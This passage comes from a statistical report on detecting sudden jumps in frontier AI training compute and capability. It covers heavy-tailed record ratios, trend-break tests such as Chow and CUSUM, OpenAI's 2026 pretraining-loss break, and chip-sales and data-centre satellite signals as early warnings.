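where σ sets the scale. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that there is a maximum possible value, at u + σ ÷ |ξ|. The analyst fits ξ and σ to the excesses alone. A high threshold leaves few data, while a low one brings in values for which the approximation is poor.

The fitted curve gives return levels. A return level is the value that the series exceeds, on average, once in N observations. If a fraction q of observations exceed u, then

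return level = u + (σ ÷ ξ) × [(N × q)^ξ − 1]

At the recent pace, we would expect about 14 records in ten years. With the Hill estimate of ξ = 0.86, the largest expected ratio among them is about 10. Across the 95% interval for ξ, that ratio ranges from 4 to about 100.

Applied to misses from the trend, the same theory gives a very different and implausible result. Seven of the twelve records since 2018 lie above the fitted line. Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to those seven, by matching their mean and variance, gives a strongly negative ξ and a maximum possible miss of 0.32 OOM. This would mean that no training run could exceed the trend by more than a factor of 2.1, so a monitor relying on the fit would treat a threefold excess as impossible. The fit gives this limit because the seven misses are small and happen to be similar in size.

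Block maxima offer another route. The analyst divides the record into equal periods, keeps the largest value from each, and fits the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(maximum ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ is a typical maximum. When ξ is zero, the generalized extreme value distribution becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp{−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)}. The theory assumes that the data in every block come from the same distribution, which is false for training compute, so the trend has to be removed first.

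The largest models released in each year from 2018 to 2025 follow a trend of 4.2× a year, with a scatter of 0.30 OOM. If deviations from the trend follow a Gumbel distribution, a year's largest model will be at least 3.6 times its trend value once in 20 years, at least 5 times (the cut-off) about once in 37 years, and at least 8.6 times once in a century. Raising ξ from 0 (the Gumbel case) to 0.2, with the same mean and scatter, only changes the fivefold estimate to once in 35 years, but it changes the estimate for a hundredfold excess from once in 9,900 years to once in 630. Eight yearly values are therefore some help in setting a fivefold alarm, but almost no use for estimating the chance of a hundredfold jump.

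### Fitting a trend when outliers are common

The scatter around a trend depends on how the analyst draws the line. Ordinary least squares penalises the square of each miss, so one wrong record can tilt the whole line. Regression with Student-t errors reduces this risk. The model is

y = a + g × t + s × e

where e follows a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Fitting it gives each point a weight of

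(ν + 1) ÷ (ν + (miss ÷ s)²)

With ν = 4, a point at distance s from the line has a weight of 1, and a point at distance 4s has a weight of 0.25.

The choice of distribution also changes how unlikely a given deviation from the trend appears. At a scatter of 0.27 OOM, a fivefold excess is 2.6 standard deviations above the trend. That is a 1-in-230 event with normal errors, but about 1 in 100 with Student-t errors with ν = 4 and the same standard deviation. Twelve records are too few to estimate ν, so the analyst has to choose it. If growth speeds up, the first few points on the new trend look like outliers and the Student-t fit gives them less weight, which makes the change harder to detect.

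Quantile regression requires no assumption about the shape of the errors. To find a line that 95% of points fall below, it weights each point's distance from the line by 0.95 if the point lies above and 0.05 if it lies below, then minimises the total. With 428 notable models, about 21 lie above the line, which is enough for a rough estimate, but with twelve records the expected number is less than one. The line also depends on which models are in the dataset. If recent small models are missing, the 95% line for recent years rises even though the frontier has not moved. For more extreme quantiles, Engelke and colleagues describe a method that uses quantile regression to fit a moderately high quantile, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the points above it.

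Adding more models to get more data can hide a heavy tail. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023), in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*, consider a mixture of two groups, one heavy-tailed with mostly low values and the other normally distributed with high values. In theory, the heavier tail determines the tail of the mixture. In a finite sample, however, the largest values may all come from the normal group, so the heavy tail doesn't show. In AI, the two groups could be a handful of established developers with steady growth and many smaller companies, any of which might suddenly obtain a huge cluster. Haxholli and Lorenzi estimate the tail of each group separately and take the heaviest. They warn that picking the largest of many noisy estimates gives too high a figure, and the estimates for AI developers would be very noisy.

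### What few, dependent and trending data allow

Nearly all these methods assume that values are independent, but record ratios are not. Overestimating one model's compute raises that model's ratio and lowers the next one. The consecutive ratios of 5.4 for FLAN and 1.3 for PaLM are probably an example.

Measurement error could also account for all of the scatter around the trend. The scatter is 0.27 OOM, while the errors in Epoch AI's "confident" estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.29 OOM, and the estimates for some of the records are less certain than that. The true deviations from the trend may therefore be much smaller than the measured ones, but errors could also be hiding a real outlier.

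Counting records avoids some of these problems, because it uses only their order. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, start from a series without any trend. The nth value is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so it is a record with probability 1/n. Eight years would bring about 2.7 records on average. If the series rises by c each step and the scatter around the trend is Gumbel, the probability settles at

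p = 1 − e^(−c)

with c measured in units of the Gumbel scale σ. For the yearly maxima, growth is 0.63 OOM a year and σ is 0.23 OOM, so c is 2.7 and p is 93%. The largest model of the year did set a record in seven of the eight years, the exception being 2024. In this model, records in different years are independent, so two years in a row without one would have a probability below 1 in 200. A long gap between records may therefore be a clearer sign of change than one unexpectedly large run, provided that the dataset is complete.

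Heavy tails weaken the effect of a trend on the number of records, since a single extreme value can stand for a long time before the trend catches up. They also make records cluster. In *Correlations of record events as a test for heavy-tailed distributions* (2011), Franke, Wergen and Krug use this clustering to test for heavy tails. They repeatedly draw small subsets from a dataset, add an artificial upward trend, and count how often the last two values are both records. If this happens more often than it would if records were independent, and the excess grows with the size of the subset, the tail is heavy. The test worked on samples of 64 values from a large set of citation counts, and in one sample it gave the same answer after the researchers removed the two largest values. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review of the field, notes that nobody had compared the test thoroughly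 with standard methods. The test does not estimate ξ, but it could suit the misses of a few dozen frontier models if an analyst can first remove the trend convincingly.

### Forecast intervals for growth

An alarm needs a range of values that would not be surprising. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple way to calculate one. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost moves by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock:

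y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

This is a random walk with drift. A shock permanently changes the level, so forecasts start from the latest value. With a straight trend line, by contrast, a shock affects only its own year, and forecasts return to the line. If m past yearly changes have a standard deviation of K, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has a typical size of about

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. Because K is also estimated, the error follows a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

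Farmer and Lafond applied this to 53 technologies, making about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only data from before the forecast date. Once they allowed for positive correlation between successive shocks, the errors grew roughly as predicted as they forecast further ahead. They found little evidence of heavy tails in the errors. This is the best evidence that taking logarithms can remove heavy tails from technological growth, although they studied falling costs, which nobody can change as abruptly as a training run's budget.

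For compute, the eight yearly growth factors give a typical growth of 4.1× a year and a K of 0.50 OOM. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile, and extending their fitted line to 4.1× a year gives a similar K of 0.47 OOM. This extrapolates well beyond their data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved only 2.3× a year.

The table gives the 90% interval around the central forecast as a factor to multiply and divide by. The trend-line column uses the twelve records since 2018.

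| Years ahead | Random walk | Trend line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 82 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 490 | 5.6 |

Starting from Grok 4, the random walk predicts a record of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year, with an upper limit of 2 × 10²⁸, above which a record would be surprising. The trend line predicts 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the same date, with an upper limit of 1.1 × 10²⁸. Lower limits matter less, since a record cannot fall. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, is low but inside both intervals.

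The random walk's intervals are probably too wide. Farmer and Lafond found that a good year for a technology tends to follow another good year, but the growth factors for compute alternate between high and low, with a correlation of −0.8 between successive years. A series that keeps returning to a trend line would alternate this way. Part of the alternation comes from the timing of releases, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra arrived in December 2023 and no model set a record in 2024. Putting the strongest possible negative correlation into Farmer and Lafond's formula cuts the five-year factor from 490 to about 22. But eight growth factors are too few to rule out permanent shocks, and a planner who assumes that compute will return to its old trend line after a jump could be badly wrong.

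### Can anyone forecast under heavy tails?

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that a single predicted number is misleading for a heavy-tailed quantity, and that policy should be based on the statistical properties of the risk instead. They were replying to Ioannidis and colleagues in a dispute over the COVID-19 pandemic. Like compute, a pandemic grows by multiplication.

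*Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of forecasting methods, turns this position into thresholds for 1/ξ. At 1 or below, the quantity is not predictable. Between 1 and 2, estimating an average may require more observations than anyone has. Taleb cautiously treats everything up to 2.5 as practically unpredictable. According to the survey, discussing the best alarm system based on average forecasts would be meaningless when 1/ξ is 2 or less.

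Record ratios fall well inside that range, since 1/ξ is 1.44 in the exponential example and even lower when estimated from the ten largest ratios with the Hill estimator. At 1.44, halving the error in an estimated mean takes almost ten times as much data, compared with four times for a quantity with finite variance, so a dozen records are too few to estimate the mean ratio well.

Defenders of forecasting can reply that a monitor has little need for the mean. Medians and the probability of exceeding a given level exist however heavy the tail is, and estimates of them converge at the usual rate. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost for a similar reason. They partly agree with Taleb, warning that point forecasts "can even be dangerous" when uncertainties are large, and conclude that forecasters should publish whole distributions and test them against historical data.

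This reply works for an alarm at five times the trend, which needs only a quantile of the misses on a log scale. It works less well for someone who needs an average on the original scale, such as a grid planner estimating expected demand in gigawatts. Farmer and Lafond's errors follow a Student-t distribution on the log scale, which gives the quantity itself an infinite mean. Uncertainty about K is enough to cause this, even if every yearly shock is normal. The planner would do better to estimate how much demand the system could withstand and how likely demand is to exceed that level.

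### Limits on the tail

Chips, power and money limit the size of any real jump, so the true variance can't be infinite. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including research and inference. Taking over all the rest would have raised its compute seven- to tenfold. Putting all its research compute into one final run, instead of about a tenth, might add another factor of ten. Together, these figures suggest a generous ceiling of about 100 times for a sudden jump on existing chips, with run length unchanged. The practical ceiling is lower, because the chips are in many buildings and other companies own most of them. The ceiling also rises as new chips arrive.

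A simple way to include a ceiling H is to cut the power law off there and rescale the probabilities. With a tail exponent of 1.44 and H = 100, the mean ratio falls from 3.3 to 2.8, and the standard deviation is 4.8 instead of infinite. With H = 1,000, the standard deviation is more than 10. The standard deviation therefore depends largely on the analyst's guess about the ceiling, so it is a poor basis for an alarm. The probability of a ratio above 10 barely changes, from 3.6% without a ceiling to 3.5% with H = 100.

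Another method stretches the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity. For ratios between 1 and H, it replaces each value R with

Z = 1 − H × ln[(H − R) ÷ (H − 1)]

With H = 100, a ratio of 8.4 becomes 8.8, 50 becomes 69, and 99 becomes 461. The analyst fits an ordinary heavy tail to Z and converts the results back, which gives a finite mean without assuming that the observed values come from a thin-tailed distribution. A softer alternative is a power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff, which makes values near the ceiling increasingly rare. Comparing this model with a pure power law requires a modified likelihood test because one family contains the other. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) explains that the usual ratio tends to 0/0 in this case.

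All of these methods need an upper limit from outside the data, because analysts cannot infer the limit from twelve records that never came near it. Estimates of chip supply and site power can provide it, and analysts should update those estimates at least as often as the trend.

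## Telling a change of trend from chance

A trend break may begin without any one record being surprising, so an analyst has to look for it across a series of records. The standard tests differ mainly in whether the analyst already has a date in mind for the break and whether the data are complete or still arriving.

### Two lines instead of one

The simplest method fits two straight segments that meet at a date T, as in the earlier trend-break equation. For each candidate T, the analyst finds the slopes that minimize the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared distances between the points and the line. The T with the smallest RSS is the estimated break.

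Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing has changed, so the analyst needs to charge for the extra parameters. One common charge is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

where n is the number of data points and k the number of parameters, including the break date. The model with the lower BIC is preferable. For the twelve compute records since 2018, the best split into two separate lines falls in October 2019, just before AlphaStar. It lowers the first term by 6.0, but the second intercept, the second slope and the date add 7.5 to the other term, so a single line is the better model.

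The estimated date of the break is often the least reliable part of the result. When the slopes before and after it are similar, removing one or two points can move the date by months, which matters if the analyst then looks for an event that happened at that time.

### Testing a date

If the date comes from outside the data, an analyst can use the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares one line through all the points with separate lines before and after the date:

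F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) ÷ 2] ÷ [RSS of two lines ÷ (n − 4)]

The 2 is the number of extra parameters, and the 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines. A large F means splitting the data improved the fit by more than chance usually would.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a reasonable date to test because heavy investment followed it. Compute records grew 4.5× a year before the release and 4.1× a year after it. The single line is steeper than either, at 5.0× a year, because the later records sit slightly higher. F is 0.42, far below the 5% cut-off of 4.46, and chance would produce a value at least that high about two-thirds of the time.

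This is weak evidence that growth stayed the same. Only four records come after the release, and the standard error of the difference between the slopes is 0.17 OOM a year. Growth would have had to rise from 4.5× to about 11× a year for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The Chow test is valid only for a date that the analyst did not choose by looking at the data. Suppose the analyst tries all seven splits that leave at least three records on each side, and reports the best one. If the seven tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% cut-off by chance 30% of the time. Neighbouring splits share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. An analyst who sees a bend in a graph and tests only that date has the same problem, because they have already searched the data by eye.

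The sup-F test, which goes back to the economist Richard Quandt, allows for having searched for the date of the change. It takes the largest F over all the candidate dates and compares it with what the largest F would be if the trend had not changed. In large samples, with the first and last 15% of dates excluded, allowing for the search raises the 5% cut-off for a change in two parameters from about 3.0 to about 5.9. The published cut-offs do not strictly apply to a line that rises with time, or to a sample of twelve points. A safer method is to simulate thousands of series with one steady trend and the same scatter, search each in the same way, and count how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real data. The compute records do not need this simulation, because their largest F is 2.6, which is below even the cut-off for a date fixed in advance.

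Bai and Perron extended the method to several breaks. Their procedure finds the best break, then tests whether adding another improves the fit by more than a search would produce by chance. Each segment must have a minimum length. If that minimum is four records, twelve records can contain at most two breaks.

### Watching as the data arrive

All these tests are designed for a fixed set of past data. If a monitor repeats one of them at the 5% level after every new record, the repeated testing will eventually produce a false alarm.

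A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is better suited to continuous watching. For each new record, the analyst calculates the surprise score z, which is the miss from the trend divided by its usual size σ, and updates

C = max(0, previous C + z − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary scatter. A second sum uses −z to catch a slowdown. The monitor raises an alarm when either sum passes 4. With these settings, the textbook averages are about 168 observations between false alarms and about 8 to detect a lasting shift of 1σ.

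Eight observations take nearly three years to collect at three frontier records a year, compared with eight hours on a production line measured hourly. Three a year is optimistic, since there were about one and a half a year from 2018 to 2025. The table uses the scatter of 0.27 OOM around the compute trend.

| Lasting shift | Factor above the old trend | Records until the alarm | Delay at 3 records a year | Delay at 1.5 records a year |
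|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.9× | 8.4 | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 2σ | 3.5× | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 3σ | 6.5× | 2.2 | 0.7 years | 1.5 years |

Changing the settings does not help much. Lowering the alarm level from 4 to 3 detects a 1σ shift about two records sooner, but false alarms then come about every 60 records instead of every 168. The delay is due more to the scarcity of records than to the choice of test.

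A change in growth rate takes longer to detect than a sudden shift of the same eventual size. If growth goes from 5× to 10× a year and three records arrive each year, each record is a further 0.10 OOM, or 0.37σ, above the old trend line. Without noise, C would be 0, 0.2, 0.9, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.9 after the first six records following the change. The alarm would come at the sixth record, two years after the change, when training runs were already four times as large as on the old trend.

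The textbook averages also assume the analyst knows the true trend and scatter. An error in the assumed growth rate builds up in the sum just as a real change would.

Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability instead of an alarm. It tracks how long ago the current trend might have begun and updates the probability of each possible starting point with every new value. In the simplest version, with one established trend, the two possibilities have these weights:

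trend continues: (1 − h) × probability density of the new value under the trend

new trend: h × probability density of the new value under a fresh trend

Here h is the chance that a change occurs at any given record, before seeing its value. Suppose changes happen once in 20 records, predictions are three times as spread out under a new trend, and a developer trains a model ten times larger than predicted. If errors are normally distributed, the probability of a change rises from 5% to 89%. If changes happen once in 100 records, it rises to 60%. With so little data, the result depends heavily on h, which the analyst has to guess, though the method at least makes that guess explicit.

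### When extreme values are common

Heavy tails make all of these methods less reliable, because one extreme value can look like the start of a new trend. If the errors in the Bayesian example follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the same tenfold run raises the probability of a change to 42% instead of 89%, since the old trend can also occasionally produce such values.

A CUSUM starting from zero raises an alarm immediately if a single record is more than 4.5σ above the trend. This happens about once in 290,000 records with normal errors and about once in 640 with the Student-t errors.

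| Method | What a heavy tail does | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-segment regression | One extreme value near the end can bend the line | Student-t errors, or a line fitted to medians | Slower to accept the first points of a real change |
| Chow and sup-F tests | An outlier can create a break or, by inflating the scatter, hide one | Shuffle the misses among the dates many times and repeat the search on each shuffle | Still requires independent misses |
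| CUSUM | One value can set off the alarm | Cap each score at 2σ, or use its rank among past scores | No alarm before the third high record |
| Bayesian detection | An outlier looks like a fresh trend | Heavy-tailed predictions | Needs more records to become confident |

The simplest rank-based check ignores how far records fall from the trend line. If a record is equally likely to fall above or below the line, the probability of seven in a row above it is 1 in 128, however heavy the tail. But seven records take more than four years at the recent pace. Capping scores also delays detection, because a monitor with capped scores would not raise an alarm until a third record after a hundredfold jump. It therefore needs a separate alarm for single extreme runs.

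### OpenAI's falling loss

Pretraining loss shows the clearest recent candidate for a trend break. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November 2026, and two days later Cotra and Denain fitted a two-segment trend to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's latest internal model.

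A steady rise in compute would not produce this shape. Under a standard scaling law,

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

where the floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are positive constants. Each fivefold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining gap above the floor, so yearly falls in loss should shrink over time. A steeper fall therefore requires faster growth in compute, better methods, or a change in the measurement.

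The sevenfold figure is less certain than the existence of a break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is unstable because the earlier slope is close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.035 a year before the break, the speed-up would be 4.5 times. The later slope also covers only about nine months, and the break date was estimated from the data. Still, at these slopes, loss fell by about 0.12 in those nine months and by less than 0.09 in the three to four years before. Searching for a break date is unlikely to produce a difference that large by chance.

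Measurement could explain part of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new one puts more text into each token, it would raise the loss per token, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the early slope look too flat. The new tokenizer could not have caused a fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured loss on code and has trained recent models on more code. OpenAI also concedes that its held-out sample is small.

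Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against the objection about code. Ivanov measured the loss of open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result barely depended on which one he used. OpenAI's models could be different, but its choice of code probably did not create the whole break.

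According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. In the figures that Kaplan published, the size of Anthropic's speed-up depends on the starting date, because three Sonnet models released over eight months have the same loss. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.016 a year from the first of these models to Mythos Preview in April 2026, or by 0.025 a year from the last. The later rate of 0.043 a year is 2.7 times the first figure and 1.7 times the second.

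### A backlog or a faster rate of discovery

The break could mean that AI research has become faster, for instance because AI now does much of it. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI managed to scale up pretraining after failing to for two years. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph, OpenAI finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model seems to have followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a very large run of three or four months.

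On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then did a few successively larger training runs on the chips it had accumulated. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", without insisting that it is what happened, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

This would be catching up after a pause, which is easy to mistake for a jump. The whole period would then be a better baseline than the flat years. Averaged from 2022 to November 2026, METR's two slopes give a fall of about 0.045 a year, so the recent rate is three to four times the long-run average. That is still fast, and the backlog of research would have to be large to account for it. But the explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require any change in how quickly researchers make discoveries.

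The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI is working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the company has used up its spare chips and saved-up ideas. If AI is speeding up research, the fall should continue or steepen. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

An analyst could learn about the cause of the break sooner from the graph Raschka would like to see, which has training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the models before and after February 2026 lie on one smooth curve, larger runs explain the break. If the later models lie below the curve, OpenAI found better data or methods, though the graph could not show whether people or AI systems found them, or when.

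### Why the capability indices did not bend

If base models suddenly began improving much faster, we might expect tests of finished models to show it. Two broad indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the METR Capability Index (MCI), have no break in early 2026. The MCI comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

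Kinniment, Shetty and their colleague Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. Improving the second skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. Scores on both indices depend on both skills, because models can use output tokens flexibly, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two skills in different proportions over time.

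The total could keep rising at the old rate while base models improved several times faster only if gains from the other skill shrank at about the same time. That is possible, since OpenAI had already made the large early gains from reasoning, but the timing would be a convenient coincidence. If the hypothesis is right, an index that held the number of output tokens fixed should start rising faster in early 2026.

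Ivanov's results make it more plausible that trends in loss and capability could diverge. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or 52% of the best open models' improvement of 13.3 points a year. If about half of progress occurs without a reduction in loss even among open models, a break in one trend need not appear in the other. Ivanov is unsure whether the share is similar for the leading closed models.

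### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Capability growth did speed up earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The two dates are six months apart, which shows that the date of a fitted break is only a loose guide to its cause. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The October date fits that release well, but April is too early for reasoning models to have caused the change.

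The ECI scores before the break are also imprecise. GPT-4's score has an interval from 115 to 133, which is wider than the 16-point gap between its score and o1's.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to, rather than by p-values. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The slowest-growing curve is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another uses separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

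Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early data, predicting later values, then adding one observation and repeating. Before comparing the curves, it chose prediction error over the next six months as the main measure. It then dropped observations in turn to see whether the ranking changed, and repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting the models. One of these filled in the days between releases, because otherwise a period with more releases can look like faster progress.

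Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For all three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. On those lines, reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish a precise growth rate.

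Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML fit a single straight line best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools, so it may not reward the skills developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of trend harder to detect. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated.

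The winning curve benefits from hindsight that a live monitor would lack. By 2026, analysts knew that separating reasoning models from other models mattered, but in mid-2024 nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because they did not yet exist.

### When the leader changes

The frontier trend can change even if no company changes its pace. Suppose one developer's largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and grows 4× a year, while a rival's uses 10²⁵ FLOP and grows 10× a year. The rival takes the lead after two and a half years, and growth at the frontier switches from 4× to 10× a year. On a log scale, each developer's steady growth is a straight line, and the maximum of several straight lines can only bend upwards. A frontier made up of steady developers will therefore sometimes seem to accelerate but never to slow down.

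nostalgebraist thinks something similar has misled people about capability. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so after its own speed-up it caught up and became the frontier. Someone who looked only at the top scores might conclude that progress had doubled twice. But neither company is moving at four times its old rate, because each sped up only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If reinforcement learning was behind both speed-ups, the second needs no new cause such as coding agents.

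The apparent trend can also depend on which of a company's models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a graph of Anthropic's scores on its own capability index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws it with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest model family at each date. METR rejects the idea that the data contain only a one-off jump. After leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, dprkay found that the data fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Anyone who fitted only a change of slope would attribute some of that jump to faster research, though part of it may have come from a bigger model.

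Compute records have the same weakness, because the twelve since 2018 come from seven developers. Only Google, OpenAI and xAI appear more than once.

### Rules for an analyst

An analyst should write down the baseline, the test, the alarm level and the treatment of doubtful records before the next large model appears. The plan also has to account for the number of tests. Checking three series for each of five developers means 15 tests a year. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass the 5% level by chance in more than half of all years. Dividing the level for each test by 15, to about 0.3%, keeps the yearly chance of any false alarm near 5%.

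Following several series is useful when their errors have different sources. ECI and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. A break that appears in both compute estimates and loss is more convincing, because a wrong guess about utilisation cannot change a loss curve. A break in only one series is still informative if the analyst worked out beforehand which series a given cause should affect.

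The analyst needs to fit a separate trend line for each developer before fitting one to the frontier. This leaves even fewer points per line, so a test on a single company will often be inconclusive. One compromise is to assume that developers have different slopes but the same scatter, and to estimate σ from all their data.

A statistical break should then be treated as a lead until someone has checked what caused it. For compute, that means finding the chips, buildings or longer training time that a larger run would need. For loss, it means asking the developer for each model's training FLOP and a second measurement on different text. Even inside access may not settle the question. METR had a high level of access at Anthropic but found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

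## Early signs from chip sales and data centre construction

A larger training run needs more chips and a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Both leave public traces before training starts. Chip makers report their revenue, data centre builders apply for permits, and satellites photograph the sites. These traces let an observer estimate in advance how much compute a developer could use.

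### Chip sales

Chip makers rarely publish the number of chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report each quarter and divides it among the types of chip each company sells. To add different types together, it converts each chip to H100-equivalents based on its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100-equivalent is 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice the H100's 16-bit speed.

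An outsider can roughly check the resulting growth rate. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 1.84× a year, from $22.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2024 to $89.0 billion in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to its *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides*. Performance per dollar grew about 1.5× a year, so the computing power Nvidia sold grew about 2.7× a year. For all AI chips, Epoch AI estimates growth of 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

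The supply of AI chips jumped in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year, then grew by about 70% a year. No extreme training run followed, so a monitor that treated the jump in sales as a sign of one would have raised a false alarm.

A single supplier's figures can be even more erratic. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by only about 65%, and a switch to more powerful chips accounts for the rest. Growth of 2.5× a year is 1.26× a quarter, so Broadcom's doubling looks extreme, although new chip generations always arrive in steps.

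Sales figures give little warning because companies install chips quickly. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation. Sellers publish their accounts some weeks after the quarter ends, when some of the chips may already be running.

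Suppliers' forecasts give an earlier sign. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, predicted $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to enable more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, of which only 1 GW was described as already under way.

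Memory, packaging and processor wafers should give an earlier signal than finished chips, because manufacturers need them first. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components covers all three, but its figures end in December 2025, too early to serve as a warning for late 2026.

### From a satellite image to H100-equivalents

To find data centres for its database, Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements and social media posts, which often give only a rough location. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers read about Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and confirmed they had found the right site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

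Together, rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation distinguish large AI data centres from warehouses and factories. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites arrive about every three days and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 cm or better, which are less frequent.

Permits help show what the builder plans. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and their capacity. That capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower. Gas turbines need a permit too, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

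Requests to connect to the grid could also give early notice, but Epoch AI makes little use of them in its method. Its one grid example is the 2024 announcements of new load by MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. A site with its own gas turbines can also start running before it connects to the grid.

The researchers estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

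IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

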